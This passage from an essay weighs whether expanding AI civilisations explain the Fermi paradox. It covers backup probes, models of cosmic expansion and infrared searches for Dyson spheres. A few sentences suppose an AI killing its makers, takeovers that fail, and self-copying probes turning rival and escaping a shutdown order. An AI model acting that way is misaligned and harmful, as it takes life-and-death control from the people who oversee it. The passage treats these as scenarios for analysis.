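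### Backups among the stars

The sky could also be silent because AI survives and could expand but doesn't. The astrophysicist Sergey Popov proposed a reason in May 2026, which *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (Ivliev, 2026) describes and criticises. Popov suggested that civilisations hand more strategic decisions to AI as they become too complex for their members to manage, and that a rational AI would drop the project of conquering a galaxy if the main motives for it were prestige and romance. Rudolf Albrecht made the related suggestion in 1988 that the technologies needed to expand into space might change the motives for doing so, and that people might end up as passengers in systems they built.

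Ivliev, an independent researcher in Vienna, replies that what is rational depends on one's goals. An AI with no interest in empires might still want a backup in case of disaster at home, or a close look at another living planet. He expects this to become affordable once AI can build, run and repair industry in space without constant help, which he guesses is 50 to 200 years away for us. If *p* is the chance of a disaster that would end a civilisation without backups, *V* is the value it puts on its survival, and *c* is the cost of the backups, then sending them is rational when

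*pV* > *c*

His estimate of *c* starts with a 10-kilogram probe travelling at 1% of the speed of light. Its kinetic energy, ½*mv*², is 4.5 × 10¹³ joules, or 12.5 gigawatt-hours, about as much as sunlight delivers to a square kilometre of space near the Earth in nine hours. The probe would travel 100 light-years in 10,000 years and cross the galaxy in 10 million. At 10% of the speed of light, the journeys would take a tenth as long, but each probe would need 100 times the energy.

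Ivliev counts about 10,000 target systems within 100 light-years, so a civilisation could send a probe to each by launching one a year for 10,000 years. If each successful probe built two or three more from local material, there would be between a million and a billion probes within a few million years.

These sums leave out the energy lost in launching the probe and whatever it needs to slow down. Ten kilograms may also not be enough to start an industry. A commenter on the 2012 LessWrong post suggested that the smallest self-sufficient industry might be too big for any starship to carry, because mining, recycling, energy and expertise all depend on one another. Civilisations would then expand only as far as they could send spare parts. Ivliev tries to avoid the problem by assuming that probes carry spares, repair themselves and copy only some of their parts. But if a probe can't make every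 part it needs, its descendants will eventually run out of the parts they can't make.

The inequality is also too simple because it ignores the danger from the probes themselves. Once *c* is tiny, the decision depends mainly on whether backups reduce the risk of extinction by more than the probes add to it, for example by becoming rivals. Ivliev would control this risk by limiting how often the probes copy themselves and keeping the ability to shut them down, but a shutdown order would take a century to reach a probe 100 light-years away.

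A cautious AI would have little reason to be conspicuous. Its probes could stay dormant for long periods, use little power, communicate rarely and avoid planets with life. Ivliev therefore distinguishes expanding from being visible. An AI could have reached thousands of stars without doing anything a telescope on Earth would detect.

### Turning inward

Ivliev also discusses John Smart's transcension hypothesis that advanced civilisations turn inward to ever denser and more efficient computation instead of spreading outward. Distance is a serious problem for a fast mind. A message to the nearest star and its reply take about 8.5 years, which would feel like 8.5 million years to a machine that thinks a million times as fast as a person. The LessWrong post *exponential solitude* calls expansion "self-sabotage" for a civilisation whose progress is accelerating, because anyone who leaves soon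 falls far behind intellectually.

One reader replied that the home star might have immortal rulers who suppress progress because it threatens their power, and that a few rebels might escape with some of the technology, hoping to develop something better far away. Ivliev's own answer is that a civilisation could keep nearly all its computing at home and still spend a tiny fraction of its resources on distant backups, which are especially valuable if everything else is in one place. It would refuse even that only if it faced no risk of local disaster or didn't care about its long-term survival.

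The case for waiting is similar. The aestivation hypothesis, which Sandberg, Armstrong and Milan Ćirković proposed in 2017, is that civilisations postpone their computing until the universe is colder and the same energy allows more of it. Critics have disputed the physics. Stars also burn fuel in the meantime, so an AI that was waiting would have some reason to travel to other stars and conserve their fuel.

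Vallstrom, in *Cooperative Evolutionary Pressure and Diminishing Returns Might Explain the Fermi Paradox*, suggests that AIs subject to evolution would face the same pressure to cooperate as living things do, and would benefit less and less from additional material wealth, much as someone with nine houses gains little from a tenth. But a small gain can still justify sending a probe that uses few resources, and not every goal has diminishing returns, since a machine built to produce as many copies of something as possible would value the trillionth copy as much as the first.

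### Would they all make the same choice?

Hart objected in 1975 that explanations based on motive must hold for every civilisation at every time, and this objection also applies to AI. *A joint analysis of the Drake equation and the Fermi paradox* (2013) says such explanations are hardly plausible if there are many independent civilisations. It calls the paradox well founded if there are at least 100 civilisations and they last long enough to fill the galaxy at 1% of the speed of light.

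A civilisation would also have to keep all its own members from launching probes. At ten US cents a kilowatt-hour, the kinetic energy of Ivliev's slower probe would cost $1.25 million, which many private individuals on Earth could afford. Building and launching the probe would cost far more today, but in a society with automated industry in space, an enormous number of people or machines might be able to do it. Stopping all of them for millions of years would probably take a singleton.

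Popov's argument could still hold despite the objection if all superintelligent machines reasoned alike, because their many separate choices would then have a common cause. But the machines would also have to share goals. Two perfect chess players who both want to win may choose the same move, while one who wanted to lose would use the same understanding of the game to choose a different move. Machines on different planets would get their goals from different makers and different training. A use for more resources is the thing they are most likely to have in common, and that favours expansion.

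The same objection counts against quiet expansion. Ivliev argues that some civilisations would expand because values differ. But then some of those that expand should also want as much energy as they can get and not care who sees them. A few careful civilisations could stay hidden by being quiet, but probably not thousands of independent ones. Ivliev's main explanation for the silence doesn't depend on quiet expansion. He concludes that no old civilisation within reach of us ever got as far as automated industry in space, and his reason is that this explanation requires no agreement among civilisations.

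### How many explosions came before ours

AI could be the filter even if there has never been an intelligence explosion anywhere else. Civilisations might nearly always die before an explosion or near its start, in wars fought with weaker AI or in takeovers that fail. Suppose that 50 million civilisations got as far as AI, as Garrett's optimistic numbers allow, and all but one in a million destroyed themselves at this stage. There would then have been 50 explosions, and to explain the silence, each would need to have had less than about a 6% chance of leading to visible expansion.

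If AI normally survives an intelligence explosion and spreads visibly, whether it kills its makers or serves them, then hardly any such explosions can have happened before ours. AI would then be a danger to us, but it wouldn't explain why we see no sign of other civilisations.

There could have been many earlier intelligence explosions only if the resulting AIs almost always died out, stayed at home or expanded too quietly for us to notice. The only plausible shared cause identified so far is a physical barrier to interstellar travel. Without such a barrier, AI could plausibly stop civilisations from expanding mainly if it kills them before it can survive without them, in which case few of those civilisations had an intelligence explosion.

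## How few earlier explosions would have filled the universe by now?

If AI almost never outlives its makers and expands, the Milky Way may be silent because no AI has done so here yet. But a machine that can cross between stars might also cross between galaxies, and then even a very rare event would have many galaxies to happen in. An explosion on Earth would then be the first that could have reached us only if neither our galaxy nor millions of others had already produced one that spread.

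### Can anyone afford to leave the galaxy?

In *Eternity in six hours*, Armstrong and Sandberg (2013) worked out what it would take to send self-replicating probes to every galaxy that a civilisation like ours could ever reach. They argue that travelling to another galaxy differs from travelling to another star mainly in taking longer. A probe coasts for nearly the whole journey, so the extra distance takes hardly any extra fuel.

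In their plan, machines start with a square kilometre of solar panels on Mercury and use the power to mine the planet and turn it into mirrors that orbit the Sun. The mirrors send back energy for more mining, so the work speeds up, and Mercury is gone after 31 years. The mirrors then power a fixed launcher, such as a long electromagnetic gun. Since the launcher provides the speed, each probe carries only the fuel it needs to stop. Its payload is an AI and a tiny factory that together weigh 30 grams. Nobody knows how to build such a payload, but an acorn weighs about a gram and grows into an oak tree that makes more acorns.

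| Engine for stopping | Speed (share of light speed) | Launch mass | Galaxies within reach | Time to collect the energy for all launches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear fission | 50% | 35 tonnes | 116 million | 30 minutes |
| Nuclear fusion | 80% | 15 tonnes | 762 million | 6 hours |
| Antimatter | 99% | 5 kilograms | 4.1 billion | 2.3 hours |

If the payload weighed 500 tonnes, as in a detailed 1980 design, collecting the energy would take about 900 to 11,400 years, which is still very short on a cosmic scale.

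Armstrong and Sandberg regard their assumptions about rockets and dust as the weakest part of their design. A fission rocket that could stop 30 grams from 99% of light speed would have to be heavier than Jupiter, so the fastest probes depend on antimatter engines that do not exist. At that speed, a speck of dust weighing about a billionth of a gram hits with about the energy of a grenade. Their design therefore sends 40 probes to each galaxy, of which they expect about one to arrive. Ten times as much dust would raise the number needed to about 700 trillion for the most distant galaxies, because the number grows exponentially with the amount of dust. Dust matters much less for the slowest probes, which need fewer than two launches per galaxy and would need at most about a thousand with ten times as much dust.

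The same calculation gives the number of galaxies from which probes could have reached us by now. Probes travelling at half the speed of light could have come from 2.6 million galaxies if they left 2 billion years ago, and from 77 million if they left 5 billion years ago. At 99% of light speed, the figures are 17 million and 388 million. Armstrong and Sandberg conclude that if we see no sign of other civilizations because we are first, intelligent life must be many orders of magnitude rarer than the Milky Way alone would suggest.

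They also suggest that a government might spread to other galaxies to stop dissidents from escaping, even if it had no use for the territory. Because space is expanding, a group that leaves fast enough can get permanently out of reach of any pursuer, so the government would have to reach those galaxies first.

### Two ways to fill a galaxy

*The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture* (Kipping, 2026) extends Hart's and Tipler's argument to the whole universe with as few assumptions as possible. In this model, a galaxy fills when an expansion starts there, which happens at an average rate *λ* (the "spawn rate") per galaxy per billion years, or when a front arrives from an expansion that started elsewhere and moves outward in all directions at speed *u*. Once full, a galaxy stays full.

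Let *X* be the average number of times that either of these would have happened to a galaxy by now. If expansions start at random and independently, the chance that a galaxy has escaped them all is *e*⁻ˣ. The same rule applies to rain on a pavement: when an average of two drops have fallen per tile, *e*⁻², or about 14%, of the tiles are still dry. The share of galaxies that are full is therefore

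*f* = 1 − *e*⁻ˣ

To find *X*, let *T* be the time since expansions first became possible and *n* the number of galaxies per unit of volume. An expansion starts in the galaxy itself *λT* times on average. For the fronts, suppose for now that space is not expanding. A front that set out *s* billion years ago has travelled a distance *us*, so it has reached our galaxy if it started within a sphere of volume (4π/3)(*us*)³ around us. That sphere contains *n*(4π/3)(*us*)³ galaxies, and each starts expansions at the rate *λ*. Adding up all the starting times from 0 to *T* turns *s*³ into *T*⁴/4, which gives

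*X* = *λT* + (π/3)*nλu*³*T*⁴

Kipping takes *n* to be 0.01 galaxies per cubic megaparsec (a megaparsec is 3.26 million light-years). A tenth of the speed of light is about 30.7 megaparsecs per billion years. If a planet could form soon after the Big Bang and evolution then took 4.5 billion years, as it did on Earth, *T* is 9.3 billion years. The first term is 9.3*λ* and the second is about 2.3 million times *λ*, so nearly all the filling comes from fronts. Half the galaxies are full when *X* is 0.69, which requires a spawn rate *λ* of about 3 × 10⁻⁷ per galaxy per billion years.

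Kipping's full calculation, which includes the expansion of space, gives a rate of 1.1 × 10⁻⁷ origins per galaxy per billion years. This is lower than the rate without expansion because galaxies used to be closer together, so early fronts passed more of them over the same distance. Over 9.3 billion years, the rate gives one origin per million galaxies. If the earliest expansions could start only 7.3 billion years after the Big Bang, which allows for the age of the oldest rocky planets known with some confidence, filling half the universe would take one origin per 240,000 galaxies.

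Speed matters far more than the starting date, because *X* depends on the cube of *u*. Raising the speed from a tenth of light speed to nearly light speed cuts the number of origins needed by a factor of a thousand, to one per billion galaxies. At Kipping's density, the observable universe contains about 130 billion galaxies. About 130,000 explosions would have filled half of it by now if each had led to an expansion at a tenth of light speed, or about 130 at nearly light speed.

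The universe also goes from nearly empty to nearly full over a fairly narrow range of rates. At a tenth of light speed:

| One origin per | Share of galaxies full today |
|---|---|
| 100 million galaxies | 0.7% |
| 10 million galaxies | 7% |
| 1 million galaxies | 50% |
| 100,000 galaxies | 99.9% |

In the static version of the model, expansions that start in the first half of the period contribute 94% of the fronts that reach a typical galaxy. A first expansion with a lead of a few billion years therefore matters much more than the many that follow it.

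The model counts expansions, and not every intelligence explosion leads to one. Even so, including fronts from other galaxies limits the number of earlier explosions much more tightly than the Milky Way's silence does alone. By the same 5% standard, *X* cannot be much above 3, which allows one expansion per 230,000 galaxies if the fronts travel at a tenth of light speed.

| Chance that an explosion leads to expansion | Most earlier explosions, counting only arrivals from our own galaxy | Most earlier explosions, counting arrivals from other galaxies too |
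|---|---|---|
| 1% | about 300 per galaxy | one per 2,300 galaxies |
| 0.1% | about 3,000 per galaxy | one per 230 galaxies |
| One in a million | about 3 million per galaxy | about 4 per galaxy |

The last column treats the Milky Way as a galaxy picked at random. But beings like us could not have evolved in a galaxy that an earlier explosion had filled, so we could only have found ours unfilled. Philosophers disagree about how much this weakens the limit.

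### A universe divided among first movers

The mathematics comes from the physics of phase transitions. When water boils, bubbles appear at random places, then grow and merge until no liquid is left. Olson (2014), in *Homogeneous cosmology with aggressively expanding civilizations*, applied equations for similar bubbles in the early universe to civilisations that expand at a large fraction of the speed of light.

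Olson explicitly assumes an intelligence explosion. Civilisations in this model reach the limits of technology soon, by cosmic standards, so all the expanding ones are equally advanced and no latecomer can take territory from an earlier one. An expansion could start by accident if someone switched on a self-improving AI with a crude goal that gave it no reason to stop at the edge of its galaxy.

In Olson's main example, fronts move at half the speed of light, and the matter they reach takes 100 million years to transform. One expansion starts every billion years in each 100 cubic billion light-years of space, a volume with about 29 million galaxies at Kipping's density. With these numbers, the universe is about 88% full today. Olson chose them for convenience, not as the most likely values. *On the Likelihood of Observing Extragalactic Civilizations* (2020) uses a later version of the model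 with only two adjustable numbers, the speed of expansion and how often expansions start.

In this example, the first expansion gets a larger share of the universe but is not the only one. An expansion that starts today ends up with about 0.3 cubic billion light-years on average, or roughly 90,000 galaxies. Without rivals, it could eventually have filled about 8,000 times as much. A very early expansion can expect several hundred times as much space as one that starts today, but by the time its front has crossed a few billion light-years, other expansions have started beyond it.

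### Why are we so early?

Kipping leaves the spawn rate open. Hanson, Martin and colleagues (2021) try to estimate it in *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare*, starting from the puzzle of why humans appeared so early in the universe's history.

About 95% of stars last longer than the Sun, and the smallest can last for trillions of years. If a civilisation requires six hard steps, a planet that stays habitable ten times as long is a million times as likely to produce one. Nearly all civilisations should then arise on long-lived planets in the distant future. If planets can stay habitable for more than a trillion years, Hanson and colleagues find that we are usually among the earliest 1% of civilisations. Even if no planet stays habitable for more than 10 billion years, we are in about the earliest 10%, assuming six hard steps.

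Their solution is that expanding civilisations, which they call "loud" or "grabby", set a deadline for others to arise. Suppose these civilisations fill the universe within the next several billion years and nobody like us can arise where they have been. Then no new civilisation will appear around small stars after that, even though these stars will shine for trillions of years. Anyone who sees an empty sky must therefore live early in cosmic history, whatever kind of planet they come from.

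The model has three parameters:

| Parameter | Evidence for it | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| How steeply the chance of an expansion rises with time | Dates in the history of life on Earth | About the sixth power of time, plausibly the third to the twelfth |
| How common expansions are | Today's date, which the model treats as typical of the dates when expansions start | Very roughly one per million galaxies |
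| How fast they spread | Nobody has seen one in the sky | More than half the speed of light |

Hanson and colleagues estimate that expanding civilisations now control 40–50% of the universe's volume. Each will eventually control between 100,000 and 30 million galaxies, and if our descendants expand too, they should meet another one in 200 million to 2 billion years. If so, an intelligence explosion on Earth could be the first in our past light cone but far from the first in the universe.

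Hanson and colleagues' figure of 40–50% depends on their assumption that today is a typical date for an expansion to start. In their model, between a third and a half of the universe is full at the average starting date, so the assumption was bound to produce a figure near that range. If no other civilisation ever expands, there are no other starting dates to compare with ours. The model describes what loud civilisations would be like if they exist, and the case that they do exist depends mainly on how well the deadline explains our earliness.

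The earliness itself depends partly on hard steps, which Mills and colleagues dispute. Kipping built a model without them for this reason.

Hanson and colleagues also consider civilisations that never expand, which they call quiet. With their middle estimate for how steeply the chance of a civilisation appearing rises over time, we should expect another civilisation to have ever existed in our galaxy only if there are more than 10,000 quiet civilisations for every loud one. To expect one that is active now, the ratio must be more than 10 million to one, even if a quiet civilisation lasts a million years. So if more than one civilisation in 10,000 expands, the Milky Way has probably never had another civilisation, and an intelligence explosion here would be the galaxy's first.

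### Or somebody had to come first

Perhaps we are early by luck, and most of the universe's civilisations have yet to appear. Loeb, Batista and Sloan (2016), in *Relative Likelihood for Life as a Function of Cosmic Time*, calculated when life is most likely to exist, without assuming any hard steps. They gave every habitable planet the same chance of life and combined the star formation rate with the lifetimes of stars of different masses. If the smallest stars can support life, it is most likely to exist about ten trillion years from now, around stars a tenth as massive as the Sun. In that case, the chance of life existing as early as today is at most 0.1%.

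Whether we are early depends on whether small stars can support life. If only stars like the Sun can, the present is close to the most likely time for life, and our timing is not puzzling. Young small stars flare violently and might strip the air from their planets. Astronomers can test whether such planets have life by looking for oxygen together with methane in their atmospheres. Loeb and colleagues point out that finding life around Proxima Centauri, the nearest star to the Sun, with only 12% of its mass, would make it clear that we are very early.

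Hanson and colleagues doubt that small stars are as barren as this solution requires. There are so many of these stars, and they last so long, that nearly all of them would have to be ruled out, not just considered somewhat less suitable. The usual reasons for ruling out small stars assume that advanced life must follow a path like ours. But many planets seem to be covered by oceans, where flares and the loss of plate tectonics might matter much less.

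If small stars can support life and there is no deadline, we are among the first to appear. Loeb and colleagues accept that this is possible, since "rare events do happen". We could then be the first in a very large region, perhaps with nobody else for billions of light-years.

Behroozi and Peeples (2015), in *On The History and Future of Cosmic Planet Formation*, estimated when Earth-like planets form. The Earth formed after about 80% of those that exist today, but that percentage depends on how long we took to evolve. If we had taken much longer, many more planets would have formed in the meantime, and the Earth would have seemed early. To avoid this bias, they compared the Earth with all the planets that will ever form. When the Earth formed, only 8% of the gas in and around galaxies had turned into stars. If the rest eventually does so, the Earth formed before at least 92% of all Earth-like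 planets. Even counting only those in the Milky Way and Andromeda, which are expected to merge in about 4 billion years, it formed before 61%.

This bears on whether we are the only civilisation there will ever be. If the universe were to have just one, and it were equally likely to arise on any Earth-like planet, the chance that its planet would be among the first 8% is only 8%. If it were to have many, it would be much less surprising for the first of them to come from an early planet. Behroozi and Peeples started by giving each total *N* a weight of 1/*N*, which treats every power of ten alike, and assumed that we are the first. The probability that there will be *N* civilisations altogether is then

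*P*(*N*) = 0.08 × 0.92ᴺ⁻¹

This gives 8% for *N* = 1 and an average of 12.5. If we are not the first, the expected total is higher. For example, if the Milky Way is a typical galaxy and has one other civilisation today, we are at least the ten-billionth in the observable universe.

The 8% figure depends on these starting weights and assumes that no civilisation interferes with future planets. If the first civilisation fills the universe, it prevents others from arising and could be the only one, however many suitable planets form later. Behroozi and Peeples's argument therefore supports expecting other civilisations only if no earlier one prevents them.

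There have been many opportunities for an earlier intelligence explosion. In *Semi-empirical Estimates of the Cosmic Planet Formation Rate*, Lapi, Boco and colleagues (2024) estimate that our past light cone contains about 10¹⁸ habitable Earth-like planets, and that a few times 10¹⁷ of them are older than the Earth. If ours would be the first intelligence explosion, then none has occurred on any of those older planets, despite their head start.

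### Slow fronts, early stops and gaps

All three expansion models assume that fronts move at a constant speed relative to the galaxies around them, stop only where they meet other fronts, and leave no room for observers like us. They also assume that matter is spread evenly through space. *Estimates for the number of visible galaxy-spanning civilizations* (2015), Olson's follow-up paper, lists this even spread as one of the model's limitations, along with using one average rate for the whole universe and assuming that all expanding civilisations behave alike. Its conclusions changed little when the rate followed a different pattern over time. Changes to the speed, the stopping rule or the treatment of observers can matter much more.

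Expansions at 1% of the speed of light would need one origin per thousand galaxies to have filled half the universe by now. At 0.1%, a front would have reached only a few neighbouring galaxies in 9.3 billion years, so filling half the universe would take about two origins for every five galaxies. Slow expansions could therefore be common without having reached us. Suppose one began 2 billion years ago in a galaxy 100 million light-years away and spreads at 1% of light speed. Its front has covered only 20 million light-years, but its first light reached us 1.9 billion years ago, so we would not be first in our past light cone.

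Expansions that stop would have a similar effect. Half the universe is full when the number of origins per galaxy times the number of galaxies an average expansion reaches is about 0.7. In Kipping's calculation, an average expansion at a tenth of light speed reaches about 680,000 galaxies. If each one stopped after a thousand galaxies, filling half the universe would take one origin per 1,400 galaxies.

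Hanson and colleagues think expansion is unlikely to stop everywhere. Species, diseases and inventions often stop spreading in one place but continue in another, and halting them completely usually takes wide coordination. Armstrong and Sandberg's design makes that coordination easier, because probes travel directly to distant galaxies and nearly every star is at most two or three generations of copies from home. A singleton could build the same limit into every probe. But other civilisations would also have to choose limits. In a universe with one origin per 1,400 galaxies, if one expansion in a thousand had no limit, those expansions alone would have filled nearly 40% of the universe by now.

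Expansion can also leave gaps. Geoffrey Landis proposed in 1998 that settlement might work like percolation, the way water seeps through porous rock. Each colony can reach only its near neighbours, and some colonies never send out new ones. On a cubic grid where every star has six neighbours, every expansion eventually stalls if fewer than about 31% of colonies send out new ones. Above that threshold, expansion can continue forever, but it leaves empty pockets surrounded by colonies that don't expand. If half of the colonies expand, at least one star in 64 stays empty, because all six of its neighbours are colonies that don't. We might live in such a pocket, in which case the galaxy could have had an intelligence explosion long before ours without anyone coming here.

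The pockets shrink quickly when colonies can travel farther. Suppose that only one colony in ten sends out new ones. A star within reach of six colonies has a 53% chance of never being settled by any of them, but for a star within reach of 100 the chance is about one in 38,000. Landis's explanation therefore works best for travellers with a short range, but Armstrong and Sandberg's probes have an extremely long one. Kipping adds that later simulations get some of their gaps from settlers who pass over unpleasant worlds, and machines would probably be less selective. A machine that needs only metal and sunlight has little reason to skip a star whose planets are too cold.

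The assumption about observers is the hardest to check. Kipping's model requires only that the regions fronts transform stop producing observers like us, not that the fronts kill anything. If an expanding AI took the asteroids and left living planets alone, or came through only to stop rivals from building probes, people could evolve in a galaxy it had already filled without knowing it. The spawn rate could then be arbitrarily high, and neither our existence nor the age of the universe would limit how many intelligence explosions came before ours. Hanson and colleagues avoid this problem by counting a civilisation as grabby only if anyone living in its territory would notice.

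## What can searches of the sky rule out?

Models of expansion predict what should have reached us by now. Astronomers can also use telescopes to look for expansions that are still on their way, and for civilisations that never left their own galaxy or star.

### How much warning light gives

Suppose an expansion starts at a distance *D* and its front moves outward at speed *v*. Its first light takes a time *D*/*c* to reach us, where *c* is the speed of light, and the front takes *D*/*v*. Astronomers could see it coming for a period of

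*D*(1/*v* − 1/*c*)

If a civilization starts expanding a billion light-years away, observers have a billion years of warning if it spreads at half the speed of light, but only about 10 million years if it spreads at 99% of the speed of light.

A fast expansion would reach most places without useful warning. If we ignore the expansion of space, light from something that began spreading *t* years ago at speed *v* now fills a sphere of radius *ct*, and the region it has reached is a smaller sphere of radius *vt* inside that one. Only observers in the shell between the two surfaces can see the expansion from outside, and this shell makes up 1 − (*v*/*c*)³ of the larger sphere's volume. At 99% of light speed, that is only about 3%.

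The same geometry gives the chance that astronomers in an unfilled galaxy see no expansion. In the static version of Kipping's model, half of all galaxies are full when an average of 0.69 fronts should have reached each one. At that point, the chance is one half raised to the power (*c*/*v*)³ − 1, where *v* is the speed of the fronts and *c* is the speed of light. If the fronts move at half the speed of light, the power is 7 and the chance is 1 in 128.

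| Speed of the front (share of light speed) | Warning from a billion light-years away | Share of the lit region that the front has not reached | Chance of an empty sky when half the universe is full |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 billion years | 99.9% | practically zero |
| 50% | 1 billion years | 88% | 0.8% |
| 90% | 110 million years | 27% | 77% |
| 99% | 10 million years | 3% | 98% |

This is why Olson and Hanson both expect that fast expanders would rarely be seen. An empty sky is overwhelming evidence against a universe half filled by expansions if they move at a tenth of light speed, but almost no evidence if they move at 99%. At that higher speed, the main reason to doubt that they exist is that none has reached us. Hanson and colleagues infer from the empty sky that expansions move faster than half the speed of light, but the sky would also look empty if there were no expansions.

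The last column of the table assumes that astronomers would recognise every transformed region whose light has reached Earth. Real searches are far less complete, and each can detect only certain kinds of civilisation.

### Heat from whole galaxies

Machines that run on starlight must eventually release most of the energy they take in as heat. In 1960 the physicist Freeman Dyson suggested that astronomers look for this heat. A civilisation might surround its star with a swarm of solar collectors, now called a Dyson sphere, which would dim the star's visible light and glow in the infrared. If it surrounded most of the stars in its galaxy this way, the whole galaxy would look unusually red.

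In *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies. III*, Griffith, Wright and colleagues (2015) looked for such galaxies in data from WISE, a satellite that mapped the whole sky at four infrared wavelengths. They began with about 200,000 objects that looked larger than a point. After removing faulty detections, crowded regions and obvious stars, they inspected the remaining 75,846 by eye. For the reddest objects, they also checked images at other wavelengths and earlier publications. They estimate that about 100,000 galaxies were large enough on the sky to have stood out if they had given off enough heat. The only earlier search of this kind in a refereed journal covered 163 galaxies.

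None of these galaxies turns more than 85% of its starlight into mid-infrared heat, and only 50 could be turning more than half. These percentages are upper limits, because the calculation attributes all the infrared light to machines and none to natural dust. The most extreme case, NGC 4355, has a well-studied active nucleus that explains its heat. In another, Arp 220, a collision between galaxies has set off a burst of star formation. A later paper, *The application of the Mid-IR radio correlation to the Ĝ sample* (2015), adds a radio test. Galaxies full of young stars usually emit radio waves in proportion to their infrared light, and there is no reason to expect the same of waste heat from machines.

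The survey detected no such civilisations among 100,000 galaxies, so the 3/*N* rule used earlier for silent planets limits them to about one per 33,000 galaxies. If one intelligence explosion in a thousand led to a civilisation like this, there could have been at most about one explosion per 33 galaxies. By comparison, the absence of arrivals from within the Milky Way allowed about 3,000 explosions in a single galaxy. The survey also partly avoids the problem that we could only have found our own galaxy unfilled, because if civilisations stay in their own galaxies, our existence doesn't guarantee that the other 100,000 are unfilled.

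The limit is weaker for civilisations that spread between galaxies, because the galaxies are then not independent trials. At the density Kipping uses, 100,000 galaxies would fill a sphere with a radius of about 440 million light-years. An expansion moving at a tenth of light speed could cross that distance in 4.4 billion years, so a single early expansion might have filled most of the sample, and its absence could be due to chance in a single case. If an expansion started at the edge of that sphere and moved towards us at 99% of light speed, it would arrive less than 5 million years after we could first see it.

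Even for civilisations that stay in their own galaxy, the survey excludes only the hottest and most complete kind of takeover. *How Much SETI Has Been Done?* (Wright, Kanodia and Lubar, 2018) calls the limit weak but a necessary first step, even though Jason Wright had worked on the survey himself. A civilisation that uses 85% of its galaxy's starlight is close to the most extreme case possible. Machines that captured all the light from one star in ten would have billions of Dyson spheres and still fall below the 25% threshold for the survey's final catalogue. In galaxies with very little dust, the capture of a few per cent of the starlight might be detectable, but the colour filters that removed stars from the data also removed many of these galaxies.

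The survey could also miss cold machines. Machines at 300 K, about room temperature, glow most strongly at a wavelength of about 10 micrometres, well within the range of WISE. At 30 K, the peak is near 100 micrometres, far beyond the satellite's longest band at 22. A civilisation that computed slowly in the cold, or sent its energy away in some other form, could fill a galaxy without appearing in the survey. One that made its own energy instead of collecting starlight could also have used up to 5.7 times as much as all the stars in its galaxy emit without exceeding the corresponding limit.

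An earlier paper from the same project, *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies. II* (2014), concluded that civilisations using nearly all of a galaxy's light are very rare in the nearby universe. That conclusion seems secure, so if Kurzweil is right that an intelligence explosion soon leads to the transformation of everything within reach, there have probably not been many earlier explosions in nearby galaxies.

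### Ten strange stars

Searches for single Dyson spheres can detect much smaller projects, but only much closer to Earth. In 2024, astronomers from Project Hephaistos, the best-known recent search, combined measurements from WISE and two other surveys for about 5 million stars within 1,000 light-years. They looked for stars that were ordinary in visible light but too bright at 12 and 22 micrometres, as if something at 100 to 300 K were absorbing part of their light. After they removed dusty young stars and other objects with natural explanations, seven small, dim stars remained, labelled A to G. A Dyson sphere would have to capture roughly 7% to 17% of the star's output to explain the extra heat. Later work added three candidates, H, I and J.

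The main alternative was that the heat came from galaxies far behind the stars. In some galaxies, thick dust hides a bright core from optical telescopes and glows strongly in the infrared. If such a galaxy lies almost exactly behind a star, optical telescopes see only the star. WISE blurs everything within about 6 arcseconds at 12 micrometres, and 12 arcseconds at 22, so it merges the two into what looks like one star with too much heat. (An arcsecond is 1/3,600 of a degree.)

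In *Background Contamination of the Project Hephaistos Dyson Spheres Candidates*, Ren, Garrett and Siemion (2024) found radio sources close to A, B and G. This was suspicious because small stars rarely emit steady radio waves, but active galaxies often do. In *High-resolution imaging of the radio source associated with Project Hephaistos Dyson Sphere* (2025), they used networks of linked radio telescopes to observe the source near G. It turned out to be an active galaxy more than 5 arcseconds from the star, and they detected no radio waves from the star itself.

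In *Archival Diagnostics for Potential Background Contaminants of Project Hephaistos Dyson Sphere Candidates*, Ren, Garrett and colleagues (2026) used existing images to check the other nine candidates. They compared each star's precise position with the centre of its infrared glow and looked for faint objects nearby. They found strong signs of a background galaxy for B and C, but nothing convincing for D, E, F and I.

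Images from the James Webb Space Telescope then settled two of those four cases. Zackrisson, Bik and colleagues (2026), in *Project Hephaistos*, report that these sharper images show a galaxy about 1 arcsecond from each of D and E. Star D supplies about 80% of the combined light at a wavelength of 5.6 micrometres, but only about 2% at 15 micrometres. A Dyson sphere with the inferred temperature would have to be so close to its star that even this telescope could not separate the two. The expansion of the universe has also stretched the light from both background objects to longer wavelengths, which confirms that they are distant galaxies.

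| Candidate | Evidence in 2026 about the source of the extra heat |
|---|---|
| G | High-resolution radio images show an active galaxy |
| D, E | Webb images and spectra show galaxies |
| B, C | Strong signs of a galaxy in archival data |
| A | Suggestive radio source at almost the same position |
| H, J | Ambiguous |
| F, I | No clear sign of a galaxy, and no Webb observation planned in the same programme |

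Passing the archival check only slightly strengthens the case for candidates F and I, because D and E also passed it and both turned out to have galaxies behind them.

Zackrisson and colleagues, who include some of the original team, also explain why the 2024 search underestimated this problem. The original team had calculated that about 1.2 stars in every 100,000 would have a suitable galaxy within 3.25 arcseconds. They applied this rate to the 200,000 stars that WISE had detected at the two longer wavelengths, which gives two or three chance alignments. But WISE may have detected some of those stars at these wavelengths only because a galaxy behind them made them look brighter. Applying the same rate to all 5 million stars gives about 60 alignments. This is an overestimate, because other steps in the search would have rejected some of them, but chance alignments could still explain all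 seven original candidates.

If every candidate turns out to be a galaxy, and if the search would have caught every partial Dyson sphere in its sample, the 3/*N* rule gives a limit of one per 1.7 million stars. That would still allow about 60,000 in the Milky Way. The real limit is looser, because a search that rejects dusty stars might also reject a real Dyson sphere that resembles one. The search also provides little evidence about structures that no longer exist. Crawford cites work by the astronomer Brian Lacki suggesting that abandoned Dyson spheres may fall apart quickly. The search is therefore evidence against nearby civilisations that currently use a substantial part of their star's light, but hardly any evidence against one that used a thousandth of it or that stopped a million years ago.

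### How much of the radio sky have we searched?

Radio searches usually look for a signal only a few hertz wide, which no known natural source produces. A strong one would be much clearer evidence of technology than a warm star. But radio searches can only find civilisations that are transmitting, while searches for waste heat could also find ones that aren't.

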